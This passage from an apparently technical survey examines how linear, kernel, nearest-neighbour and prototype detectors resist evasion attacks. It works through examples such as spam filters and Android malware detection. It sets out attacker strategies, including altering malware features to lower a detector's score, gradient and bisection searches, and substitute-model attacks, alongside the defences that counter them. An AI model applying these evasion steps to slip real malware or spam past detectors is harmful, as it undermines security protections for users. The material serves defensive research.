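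Xu and colleagues prove that the first term also protects against altered data. Suppose an adversary may change the training examples by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, as long as $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$. Minimising the hinge loss under the worst such changes gives the same detector as minimising the sum above. This is because a change of size $\|\delta_i\|$ adds at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$ to the loss, so the adversary can add at most $c\,\|w\|_*$ in total. The adversary can reach this maximum by making a change of size $c$ to one example that the detector already gets wrong. The theorem assumes that no flat boundary separates the two classes, so such an example always exists.

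Penalising a norm of the weights defends against input changes measured in the dual norm. The standard SVM penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which defends against changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The defender should penalise the largest absolute weight if changes are measured in the ℓ1 norm, and the sum of the absolute weights if they are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

The theorem is a better guide to which norm to penalise than to how heavily to penalise it, because the whole training set shares the budget $c$. Xu and colleagues do not give each example its own budget of $c$, since the total could then reach $nc$ and the detector would be too cautious. Sharing the budget makes sense for random noise, but a spammer can disguise every message she sends.

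Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the choice of norm on spam and malicious PDF files. The spam filter used 200 yes/no word features, and the PDF detector counted 114 keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. In both cases the attacker wanted to change as few features as possible. The SVM with a penalty on the largest weight performed best as the number of changes grew. They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 so that the detector would classify it as an 8. The SVM with the largest-weight penalty was again more secure against an ℓ1 attack, while the standard SVM was more secure against an ℓ2 attack, as the theory predicts.

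Even weights have a practical drawback. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights sets many of them to zero, which saves memory and computing time on a phone, but a penalty on the largest weight leaves nearly all of them in use. Demontis and colleagues propose a compromise, the octagonal penalty:

$$(1-\rho)\,\|w\|_1+\rho\,\|w\|_\infty ,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

Raising $\rho$ gives up zero weights in return for security. In their tests, this detector was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights.

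They also measured how evenly a detector spreads its weights, using $\|w\|_1/(d\,\|w\|_\infty)$ for $d$ features. This is 1 for the weights (1, 1, 1) and 1/3 for (3, 0, 0). On the PDF files, the octagonal detector was more secure than the standard SVM despite having less even weights. The measure counts every weight, including those of keywords that raise the score, which are of no use to an attacker who can only add keywords.

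Sparsity can help defend against attacks whose size is measured by the ℓ∞ norm. Natural data are often sparse, meaning that a few components carry most of the information. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) used this property by making the input sparse before passing it to a linear classifier. They showed, in theory and on handwritten digits, that this reduces the effect of ℓ∞ attacks. These attacks benefit from many tiny changes at once, so it makes sense to limit how many reach the classifier.

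### An Android malware detector

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware. Drebin reads an app's code and its manifest, the file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. Each feature records whether a particular string, such as a permission, a system call or a web address, is present. The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 features, out of more than a million, that best separated the two classes.

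Demontis and colleagues' secure version, Sec-SVM, is trained like a usual SVM but with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. If no weight exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, $k$ changes can lower the score by at most $0.5k$. The limits have much the same effect as a penalty on the largest weight. They chose the limits by testing candidate detectors on ordinary data and under simulated attack.

They compared the detectors in five scenarios:

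1. The attacker changes nothing.
2. She runs the app through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying, without considering the detector.
3. She knows the features and has her own collection of apps. She adds features that are more common in benign apps and removes those more common in malware.
4. She also knows that the detector is an SVM, so she trains a substitute on her collection and attacks that.
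5. She knows the detector's exact weights.

In the last three scenarios, the attacker goes through the features from the largest known or estimated weight to the smallest. She adds a missing feature if its weight is negative and, where removal is allowed, removes a present one if its weight is positive. She never removes anything from the manifest, because that might break the app.

All detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1% of benign apps. With no attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the best detector, which averages 50 SVMs and caught over 96%. DexGuard lowered detection only slightly, and never below 90%. An attacker who knew the weights lowered it far more, cutting the standard SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app, but needed 15 changes to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, although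 the increase from 2 to 15 is 7.5-fold. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

These figures are more reliable than most results of simulated attacks. Each yes/no feature contributes to a linear score independently, so an attacker who knows the weights can get the lowest possible score for a given number of changes by making the most useful permitted changes first. Real apps are harder to alter than lists of features, so if anything the simulation overstates what a real attacker can do.

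The attacker's best changes were mostly to add features against the standard SVM and to remove them against Sec-SVM. One of the most common additions was a permission to use stored credentials, which only 0.05% of malware requested. The removed features were common in malware, such as a call that looks up the phone's network operator. Sec-SVM's tuning had given features typical of malware larger weights than features typical of benign apps, so removing a malware feature lowered the score more than adding a benign one.

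After enough changes in the third scenario, malicious apps had almost the same features as benign ones. No detector can separate apps with identical features, so better training can't overcome this limit of Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues conclude that defenders also need features that are hard to manipulate.

Equal weights are best only if all changes take the same effort. Otherwise, evasion depends on a feature's weight per unit of effort, so a feature that takes five times as much effort to change can have five times the weight without making evasion easier. Demontis and colleagues suggest giving such features more weight, but warn that they may be very difficult to identify.

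### Kernels as similarity functions

A flat boundary can't enclose a group of examples, but a kernel detector can draw a curved one. A kernel is a similarity function $k(x,x')$ that equals the inner product of two transformed feature lists, $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$. The detector is linear in the transformed features, but it only ever has to compute similarities:

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b .$$

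The training examples $x_i$ with $\alpha_i>0$ are called support vectors. Each malicious support vector raises the score in proportion to its similarity to the input, and each legitimate one lowers it.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel turns Euclidean distance into similarity:

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}.$$

Identical inputs have a similarity of 1. A larger $\gamma$ makes the kernel narrower, so similarity falls faster with distance. At a distance of 4, the similarity is 0.85 for $\gamma=0.01$ and 0.0003 for $\gamma=0.5$.

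Part of the formula for linear detectors carries over. A change $\delta$ moves the transformed input by at most $\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\|\delta\|_2$, which follows from a more general result by Xu and colleagues. If $w$ now stands for the weights on the transformed features, an evasion has an ℓ2 cost of at least

$$\frac{g(x)}{\sqrt{2\gamma}\;\|w\|_2}.$$

This is a lower bound, because the attacker can't reach every point in the transformed space by changing a real input. For the same score and weights, the bound is about seven times larger for $\gamma=0.01$ than for $\gamma=0.5$. By this measure, narrow kernels look less secure, though training with a different $\gamma$ also changes the weights.

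### Flat regions and gradient attacks

Experiments with gradient attacks often suggest the opposite, because a narrow kernel makes the score almost flat away from the support vectors. Suppose a detector has one feature and two support vectors, a malicious one at 0 and a legitimate one at 10, both with $\alpha=1$. The attacker starts at 0 and moves towards 10. The table shows how steep the score is halfway between the two support vectors and how far the attacker must move to evade detection.

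| | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the score at 5 | 0.16 | 0.00004 |
| Distance to a passing input, b = 0.1 | 5.64 | 7.85 |
| Distance to a passing input, b = −0.1 | 4.36 | 2.15 |

With $b=0.1$, the narrow kernel makes the attacker go 39% further, which is a real gain. It also makes the score about 4,000 times flatter at the midpoint, so gradient descent may stop there even though a passing input exists. The attacker can find one without the gradient by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 10 and checking whether the midpoint passes, which locates the boundary to within 0.1 in seven queries.

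With $b=-0.1$, the narrow kernel makes evasion easier. The score is close to $b$ far from all support vectors, so this detector classifies unfamiliar inputs as legitimate. The attacker only has to move a sample away from known malware and does not have to make it resemble anything legitimate.

A defender who uses a narrow kernel therefore has particular reason to choose a boundary that encloses the legitimate examples, as Biggio and colleagues suggested. In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) report that the choice of kernel is crucial to security. For spam and PDF malware detection, they improved security further by weighting the two kinds of error differently and by varying kernel parameters. Both adjustments produced boundaries that enclosed the legitimate data better.

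Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied kernel width in more detail in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. They trained RBF detectors to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart and attacked them with up to 30 steps of gradient descent. The results for the digits 3 and 4 are typical.

| γ | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that turned a 3 into a "4" | Attacks that turned a 4 into a "3" |
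|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The same attack always succeeded against linear detectors. On a spam dataset, the effect was weaker and required much narrower kernels. The share of spam that the attack got past the detector fell from 41.8% at $\gamma=0.2$ to 13.3% at $\gamma=100$, while accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%.

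Han and Rubinstein attribute gradient descent's failures to the gap between the two classes. When the support vectors of opposite classes are far apart relative to the kernel's width, descent makes the input less like its own class without making it more like the other. The input then gets stuck in the gap or moves away from the boundary. The attack usually failed when few support vectors were within $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$ of one from the opposite class. A defender can use this to predict whether gradient descent will work, but not whether another attack would.

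Their improved attack shows that the low success rates can be misleading. It targets detectors that compute a score for each of several classes and choose the highest. Plain descent can lower the top two scores together without changing their order, so the new attack lowers the ratio of the highest score to the second highest. For detectors of all ten digits with $\gamma=0.5$, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. The average ℓ1 change was about 18, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear detectors, so the narrow kernel no longer showed an advantage.

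On a second set of digits, the new attack succeeded only 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for plain descent. The second-highest score was always negative there, so lowering the ratio might not help. The attack also doesn't work on a detector with only two classes, such as a spam filter, because one class's score is the negative of the other's and the ratio is always −1.

The low success rates against two-class detectors therefore show only that gradient descent failed. Han and Rubinstein did not try a gradient-free attack on these detectors. However, they showed on the ten-digit detectors that an attacker doesn't need the real detector's gradient. When the attacker used their new attack on a substitute trained on different images, 65% to 72% of the altered images also fooled the real detector. The substitutes had the same kernel width as the real detectors, so the test doesn't show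 how well a substitute with a wider kernel and a smoother score would work.

The success of an evasion attack can also depend on where the search starts. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) gives an example in which descent from the original input may find no input that passes an RBF detector. An attacker with even one legitimate example that passes can instead test points on the straight line between it and her own input. Since the score changes continuously, the line must cross the boundary somewhere. If the crossing is far from her original input, the narrow kernel has increased the change needed to evade detection along that line, though a smaller change in another direction may also work.

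## Nearest-neighbour and prototype detectors

Whereas a kernel detector adds up an input's similarity to many stored examples, a nearest-neighbour detector gives the input the class of the closest one. It may store the whole training set or only a few prototypes, which are points that the defender chooses or learns to represent each class. For some distances, the defender can calculate exactly how much an attacker must change an input to change its predicted class, which is rarely possible with kernel detectors or neural networks.

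### Cells and walls

Every stored point has a cell around it, which contains all the inputs closer to it than to any other stored point. A malicious input evades detection when a change moves it into the cell of a legitimate point. If the change only moves it into the cell of another malicious point, the detector still classifies it as malicious.

Under Euclidean distance, these walls are flat. Write $w$ for a prototype of the input's own class and $v$ for one of the other class. An input $x$ lies on the wall between them if $\|x-w\|_2^2=\|x-v\|_2^2$. When both sides are multiplied out, $\|x\|_2^2$ cancels and leaves a linear equation. A detector with one prototype per class is therefore a linear detector, and the dual norm again gives the cheapest evasion. For an input $z$, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give it as

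$$\frac{\|z-v\|_2^2-\|z-w\|_2^2}{2\,\|v-w\|_*}.$$

Take $w=(0,0)$, $v=(4,3)$ and $z=(1,0)$. The squared distances are 1 and 18, so the top of the fraction is 17.

| Attack cost | Dual norm of (4, 3) | Cheapest crossing | Where the input ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 17/10 = 1.70 | (2.36, 1.02) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 17/8 = 2.13 | (3.13, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 17/14 = 1.21 | (2.21, 1.21) |

With more stored points, the attacker has to get closer to some legitimate point than to every malicious one. Suppose $z$ is malicious and the defender adds a second malicious prototype at (3, 0). The ℓ2 attacker's old destination, (2.36, 1.02), is now closest to the new prototype, so it is classified as malicious. The nearest point to $z$ on the boundary between (3, 0) and (4, 3) is (1.7, 2.1), which is also further from (0, 0) than from (4, 3). The minimum ℓ2 distance the attacker has to move is therefore now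 2.21.

Here it was enough to check each wall separately, but in general the nearest passing point may lie where several walls meet. Standard software can find it quickly by minimising distance subject to linear constraints. The defender repeats this for each legitimate prototype and takes the smallest distance.

The shape of the cells also affects which attacks work. If no stored message has an attachment, adding attachments to an input raises its squared distance to every stored message by the same amount, so its nearest neighbour doesn't change. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes an argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that nearest-neighbour classifiers are naturally robust because their cells extend far in directions in which the data don't vary. Many researchers think adversarial examples exploit those directions.

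The argument doesn't cover an attacker who moves an input directly towards stored examples of the other class. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier still got 78% of images right after changes that reduced a robustly trained neural network's accuracy to 0%. The paper also describes an attack built for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which moved each image away from neighbours of its own class and towards neighbours of other classes. The resulting images began to look like digits of the target class.

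### The half-difference bound

The formula above depends on flat walls, but the triangle-inequality argument that gave the spam message a certified radius of 3 works for any metric. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the nearest stored point of its own class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest point of any other class. A change of size $r$ can't alter the decision while $a+r<b-r$, so the minimal adversarial perturbation is at least

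$$\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

In the example with two prototypes, the distances are 1 and 4.24, and the bound is 1.62. The exact ℓ2 cost was 1.70.

The half-difference bound can be much smaller than the exact minimum perturbation. Since $b^2-a^2=(b-a)(b+a)$, the exact ℓ2 distance to the boundary between two prototypes is the half-difference multiplied by $(a+b)/\|v-w\|_2$. This factor is 1.05 in the example, but it is large when the input is much farther from both prototypes than they are from each other, as is often the case for images with hundreds of pixels. For a detector that Voráček and Hein trained on MNIST, the half-difference bound averaged 0.39 and the exact minimum averaged 1.99.

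The simple bound has the advantage of generality. Voráček and Hein point out that it doesn't even require the inputs to be lists of numbers. For example, if a message is 4 edits away from the nearest stored spam message and 15 away from the nearest legitimate one, the bound is 5.5, so changing the message by five or fewer edits can't get it classified as legitimate. The bound does require the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality, which cosine distance and squared Euclidean distance can violate.

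### When the attacker and the detector use different measures

The half-difference bound requires the attacker's change to be measured with the same distance the detector uses, so that a change of size $r$ alters the distance to any stored point by at most $r$. If the detector in the example uses ℓ2 but the attacker's change is measured in ℓ∞, the bound of 1.62 is wrong, because a change of 1.21 is enough to evade detection.

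A defender can correct for the mismatch by dividing the bound by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of features, because a change with an ℓ∞ size of $r$ has an ℓ2 length of at most $\sqrt{D}\,r$. This weakens the bound, more so when there are many features. In two dimensions the corrected bound is 1.15, which is still useful, but for an image with 784 pixels the defender would have to divide by 28.

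Where feasible, it is better to calculate the exact size of the smallest change that evades the detector, using the attack measure in question. Voráček and Hein worked out which combinations of detector distance and attack measure allow this in polynomial time when every feature lies between 0 and 1, as pixel brightness does. Polynomial time means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

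| Detector's distance | ℓ1 attack cost | ℓ2 attack cost | ℓ∞ attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| ℓ2 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A defender who isn't sure which of the three attack costs applies therefore has good reason to use Euclidean distance, because its flat decision boundaries make the problem manageable for all of them.

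When the detector uses ℓ1 distance, the boundary between two prototypes' regions bends. Each feature contributes separately to the difference between the distances to the two prototypes, and its contribution changes only while its value is between theirs. If the attacker's value is far below both prototypes' values and those are close together, she gains nothing until she has moved the feature nearly all the way, then gains the full benefit over the short gap between them. Choosing which features to move is a knapsack problem, like choosing which words to add to spam. If the size of her changes is measured in ℓ∞ distance instead, she can move every feature by the full amount allowed, so she doesn't have to choose among them and the problem becomes easy.

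When the detector uses ℓ∞ distance, the attacker's problem is easy for a single pair of prototypes but becomes hard when the input's own class has many, since she must get far enough away from all of them. Voráček and Hein construct a case in which getting away from each one requires an extreme value in at least one of three particular features. Deciding whether she can meet all these conditions together is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, so even deciding whether a given prototype of the other class can ever be the nearest is NP-complete.

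These are worst-case results, and bounds can still be tight in practice. Voráček and Hein used proofs and attacks to place the robust accuracy of an ℓ∞ detector on MNIST between 78.68% and 78.86% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Hardness also gives the detector little protection, because an attacker rarely needs the smallest change that evades it.

### Trained prototypes on handwritten digits

Because the lower bounds are quick to compute, Voráček and Hein could use them in training. They adjusted the prototypes to maximize the average bound on the training images, while capping each image's contribution. Without the cap, a few images could gain very large margins at the expense of many others.

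Their ℓ2 detector for MNIST has 400 prototypes for each digit. Computing the exact minimum for an ℓ2 attack took about half a second per image. This could require a separate optimisation for each of the 3,600 prototypes of other digits, but quickly computed bounds reduced the number to fewer than two per image on average.

The table compares it with a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores the training set, and with an earlier trained prototype classifier by Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann. All the robust accuracy figures are exact.

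| Classifier | No attack | ℓ2 changes up to 1.58 | ℓ2 changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Earlier trained prototypes | 95.8% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3% | 73.0% | 56.1% |

On unaltered images, the nearest-neighbour classifier is almost as accurate as the best of the three, but at a radius of 2 its robust accuracy is less than half as high, probably because it keeps every odd-looking training image. A strangely written 4 that resembles a 9 has its own small cell among the 9s, and an attacker can alter a 9 so that it falls in that cell. Training can move prototypes away from such places.

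Saralajew and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of only 34.4% at 1.58 for their own classifier because they used the half-difference bound. The exact figure for the same classifier is 67.1%, so a low certified figure may result more from the proof than from a weakness in the detector.

This caution also applies to the comparison with neural networks. The best deterministic proof for a network at 1.58 guaranteed a robust accuracy of 62.8%, well below the prototypes' 73.0%. But attacks on that network left 81.9% of images correctly classified, so its true robust accuracy could be higher than the prototypes'. Voráček and Hein have shown that their detector has the better guarantee, but not that it is harder to evade.

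Results were much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The trained ℓ2 prototypes classified 49.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 77% for the better certified networks. Voráček and Hein expected this, because Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of thing.

### How many neighbours should vote

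Many nearest-neighbour detectors take a majority vote among the $k$ closest examples, which should reduce the influence of unusual examples. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies how much this helps as the training set grows.

If $k$ stays fixed and malicious and legitimate examples are mixed together around an input, more training data makes the detector easier to evade, because the smallest change that alters the decision shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

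A larger training set gives the attacker more places to try. With enough data, any region around her input, however small, contains many separate groups of $k$ neighbours. Suppose 10% of the examples in the region are legitimate. With $k=1$, she needs about 29 separate places for a 95% chance that legitimate examples win the vote in at least one of them. With $k=3$ she needs about 106, with $k=5$ about 350 and with $k=11$ about 10,000. A larger $k$ raises the number of places she needs, but for any fixed $k$, a large enough training set will provide them.

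Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this lack of robustness. If one class made up 10% of the examples everywhere, a detector with $k=1$ and plenty of data would still be right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the best possible rule. The result doesn't apply in regions where all the examples belong to one class. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the detector is robust in the interior of such a region, even for a fixed $k$.

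The best possible rule for accuracy is the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier class. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that a nearest-neighbour detector approaches its robustness if $k$ grows at least as fast as a multiple of

$$\sqrt{D\,n\log n}$$

for $n$ training examples and $D$ features. At this rate, the vote is close to the true proportion in every neighbourhood at once, which leaves no lucky places for the attacker to find. But $k$ becomes impractically large. With 10,000 examples and 20 features, the expression is about 1,360, even before multiplying by the constant.

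They left open whether $k$ has to grow that fast. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows that, for a closely related goal, it is enough for $k$ to grow faster than $\log n$, which is a much slower rate. For 10,000 examples, $\log n$ is about 9. Judging by the numbers above, the logarithm probably appears because the number of places the attacker needs grows exponentially with $k$, while the number available grows roughly in proportion to $n$. So $k$ has to grow faster than $\log n$ to keep the number needed above the number available. The paper also proves that growing only in proportion to $\log n$ isn't always enough. Its counterexample has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose value is also the probability of the positive class. Near 0.5 the classes are almost evenly mixed, and the vote is wrong too often.

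Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also proposed a way to keep $k=1$ when the detector is in use. It consults many neighbours beforehand, to decide which training examples to store:

1. For each training example, look at a large number of its neighbours. If their labels agree strongly enough, record the majority as the confident label. Otherwise record none.
2. Mark the example for keeping if its own label matches its confident label and every example within a distance $r$ has that same confident label.
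3. Remove as few of the unmarked examples as possible, so that no two remaining examples within $r$ of each other have different labels.
4. Use an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector with the examples that remain.

In the experiments, more than 95% of the neighbours had to agree. With 2,000 training examples, the formula requires about 157 neighbours. The second step is there because simply keeping the largest well-separated set is unstable, even with a lot of data.

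They tested the method on three datasets. The first, Halfmoon, is artificial and has two features and 2,000 training examples. On the second, the detector had to tell the MNIST digits 1 and 7 apart after training on 1,000 images of each. On the third, it trained on 500 examples and had to decide from seven physical measurements whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older than 10.5 years. One attack moved the input straight towards the nearest example of the other class. Another created inputs to fool a smooth kernel classifier trained on the same data, then used them against the real detector.

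The modified detector did better than ordinary nearest neighbours on Halfmoon and the abalone data at every attack size. On the digits it was slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. This fits the theory, which requires the training set to be large relative to the number of features. But neither attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the experiments may overstate how robust all these detectors are.

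### Searching the cells and pruning the training set

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) measured how much weak attacks can mislead about a classifier's robustness. Its attack for $k=1$ finds the closest point to the input in each cell of the other class, then takes the closest of these. For Euclidean cells, this always finds the smallest change that causes misclassification.

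The experiments used nine datasets with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and measured the size of each change by ℓ∞ distance. For the digits 1 and 7, compressed to 25 features, a simple attack that moved inputs straight towards examples of the other class required an average change of 0.161, while the exact search needed 0.070. The simple attack therefore made the detector look more than twice as robust as it was.

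For larger $k$, each cell corresponds to a set of $k$ neighbours, and the number of possible sets grows roughly as $n^k$. With 2,000 training examples and $k=3$, there are 1.3 billion possible sets. Yang and colleagues therefore search only the cells that contain the 50 nearest training examples of the other class. With $k=3$, this search found smaller changes than the other attacks on all nine datasets. The changes were larger than the exact minimum for $k=1$ on every dataset. This is consistent with the idea that voting makes the classifier harder to evade, but doesn't prove it, because the exact minimum for $k=3$ may be smaller than the changes the search found.

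Adversarial pruning removes as few training examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. An input identical to a stored example is then at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so by the half-difference bound no change smaller than $r$ can alter its classification. If the input is at distance $s$ from the nearest stored example of its own class, the other class is at least $2r-s$ away and the guarantee falls to $r-s$, so pruning works best when new inputs closely resemble stored ones.

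Yang and colleagues choose which examples to remove by connecting every pair that is too close and has different labels, then looking for the smallest set that includes at least one example from each pair. A matching algorithm finds this set efficiently when there are two classes. Finding it is NP-hard with three or more, but a greedy method still separates the classes while removing at most twice as many examples as necessary.

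The table gives results for $k=1$ and $r=0.3$. The last column is the size of the smallest change that evades the detector, averaged over 100 test inputs that it classified correctly.

| Dataset | Examples kept | Accuracy before and after | Cheapest evasion before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
| Forest cover | 1,417 of 2,000 | 72.5%, 68.5% | 0.066, 0.289 |
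| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |
| Clothing (two types) | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| Fourclass | 453 of 662 | 100%, 75.0% | 0.090, 0.278 |

The gain came with little loss of accuracy on the cancer data but a large loss on Fourclass, where the detector went from no mistakes to misclassifying a quarter of the test inputs. The last column leaves those mistakes out, so it should always be read with the accuracy figures. Even a useless detector that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in this sense. Raising $r$ to 0.5 on the clothing images left only 6,000 examples, and accuracy fell to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

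Adding altered examples to the training set worked much less well than pruning. Li and colleagues had found this kind of retraining effective for other detectors, but on eight of the nine datasets it made the nearest-neighbour detector easier to evade than with no defence. A plausible explanation is that every added example has its own cell, so an altered example that has crossed into the other class's region creates a new decision boundary close to that class's inputs.

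Pruning matched the method of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri on four datasets and beat it on the other five. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because pruning approximates what they call the $r$-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy for changes of size $r$. The earlier method instead approaches the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier, which may not itself be robust.

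Suppose an input has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and is legitimate if the value is between 4.5 and 5.5 and malicious otherwise. The Bayes optimal classifier makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs, but an attacker whose input is just outside the legitimate range can evade it with a tiny change. With $r=1$, protecting the legitimate inputs means giving up on every malicious input within 2 of that range, which is 40% of all inputs. The $r$-optimal classifier instead labels everything malicious and misclassifies only the 10% of inputs that are legitimate.

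For a spam filter, that would mean blocking all legitimate mail. The definition counts both kinds of mistake equally and protects both classes from alteration, even though senders of legitimate mail aren't trying to get it blocked. A defender would need to adjust both assumptions before using the result.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning but did not prove how well it works on new data. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that pruned nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers approach the $r$-optimal classifier as the training set grows.

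### Classes at varying distances

Pruning applies the same $r$ everywhere, although some groups of examples are much further apart than others. Suppose there are malicious inputs at 0 and 12 on a line, and legitimate ones at 2. A detector can tolerate changes of nearly 1 to the inputs at 0 and nearly 5 to those at 12. If the defender sets $r=1$, he asks for far less protection at 12 than he could have. If he sets $r=3$, he can't protect the inputs at both 0 and 2, so he has to give up one group.

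Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri propose a different ideal classifier, which doesn't require the defender to choose a radius. It agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier wherever inputs naturally occur. Elsewhere, it uses the label it gives the nearest naturally occurring input. On the line, this puts the boundaries at 1 and 7, halfway between neighbouring groups, which is as far as a boundary can be from both.

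They prove that this classifier is exactly as accurate under attack as the Bayes optimal classifier is without one, if the attacker can change each input only to points that are closer to it than to any natural input of the other class. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have larger protected regions around every input, though one can have larger regions around some. In the example, moving the second wall from 7 to 3 would let the detector tolerate a change of nearly 9 at 12, but less change to the legitimate inputs at 2. A defender who expects only malicious inputs to be altered might well prefer this, and it would not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

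Nearest-neighbour detectors approach this ideal if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$. Kernel classifiers do too, if similarity falls off quickly enough with distance and the kernel narrows slowly enough as data accumulate. Some histogram classifiers, which divide the space into boxes and take a vote in each, approach the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier but never approach the robustness of this ideal.

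Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri put accuracy first, so their classifier would still label the narrow strip in the earlier example as legitimate, and a small change could move a nearby malicious input into the strip, where it would evade detection. They leave open whether another definition would balance accuracy and robustness better for all kinds of data.

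## Learned distances and embeddings

The nearest-neighbour and prototype detectors described so far use a distance that the defender picks in advance. A defender can also learn the distance from labelled examples. This often makes a detector more accurate on ordinary inputs, but it can let an attacker evade the detector with a much smaller change to the input.

### Fitting a distance to the labels

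Metric learning usually means choosing the matrix $M$ of a Mahalanobis distance so that examples of the same class end up close together and examples of different classes end up far apart. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) does this by imagining a randomised nearest-neighbour rule. For each training example $x_i$, the rule picks another example $x_j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_M(x_i,x_j)^2}}{\sum_{l\ne i}e^{-d_M(x_i,x_l)^2}},$$

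so it mostly picks near ones. NCA looks for the $M$ that gives the highest average probability of picking an example of the same class. Another method, large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), keeps each example close to a few neighbours of its own class and keeps other classes at least a margin further away.

Both methods favor a matrix that heavily weights a feature that hardly varies within a class, even if the classes differ only slightly on it. This makes sense for ordinary inputs. If a feature is near 0 in malicious files and near 1 in legitimate ones, and usually varies by only 0.05, it will almost never cause the detector to misclassify a file. But an attacker isn't limited to natural variation and may find it easy to change the feature by 1.

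Suppose a detector stores a malicious example at (0, 0) and a legitimate one at (4, 1), and the attacker's input is also at (0, 0). The table compares Euclidean distance with a learned distance that multiplies the second feature's squared difference by 100.

| | Equal weights | Second feature weighted by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the classes | 17 | 116 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary | 2.06 | 0.58 |
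| Smallest ℓ1 change | 2.13 | 0.58 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change | 1.70 | 0.56 |
| Where the ℓ2 attack ends | (2, 0.5) | (0.02, 0.58) |

The classes are now much further apart by the detector's measure, but the attacker needs less than a third of the ℓ2 change she needed before. She changes almost only the second feature, where a small change now has a large effect on the measured distance.

The figures in the ℓ2 row come from a version of the two-prototype formula that Wang and colleagues derive for any matrix $M$ in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*. With $w$ again for the stored example of the input's own class and $v$ for the other, the smallest ℓ2 change that takes an input $x$ to the boundary is

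$$\frac{d_M(x,v)^2-d_M(x,w)^2}{2\,\|M(v-w)\|_2},$$

or zero if $x$ is already closer to $v$. Multiplying $M$ by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so only the relative weights matter.

The learned distance also did worse here for a geometric reason. The midpoint between two stored examples is equally far from both under every Mahalanobis distance, so the boundary between them always passes through it. Under Euclidean distance, the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the examples, and tilting it brings it closer to both. So for an input that coincides with a stored example, no choice of $M$ can put this boundary further away in ℓ2 distance than Euclidean distance does.

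### When learning the distance helps

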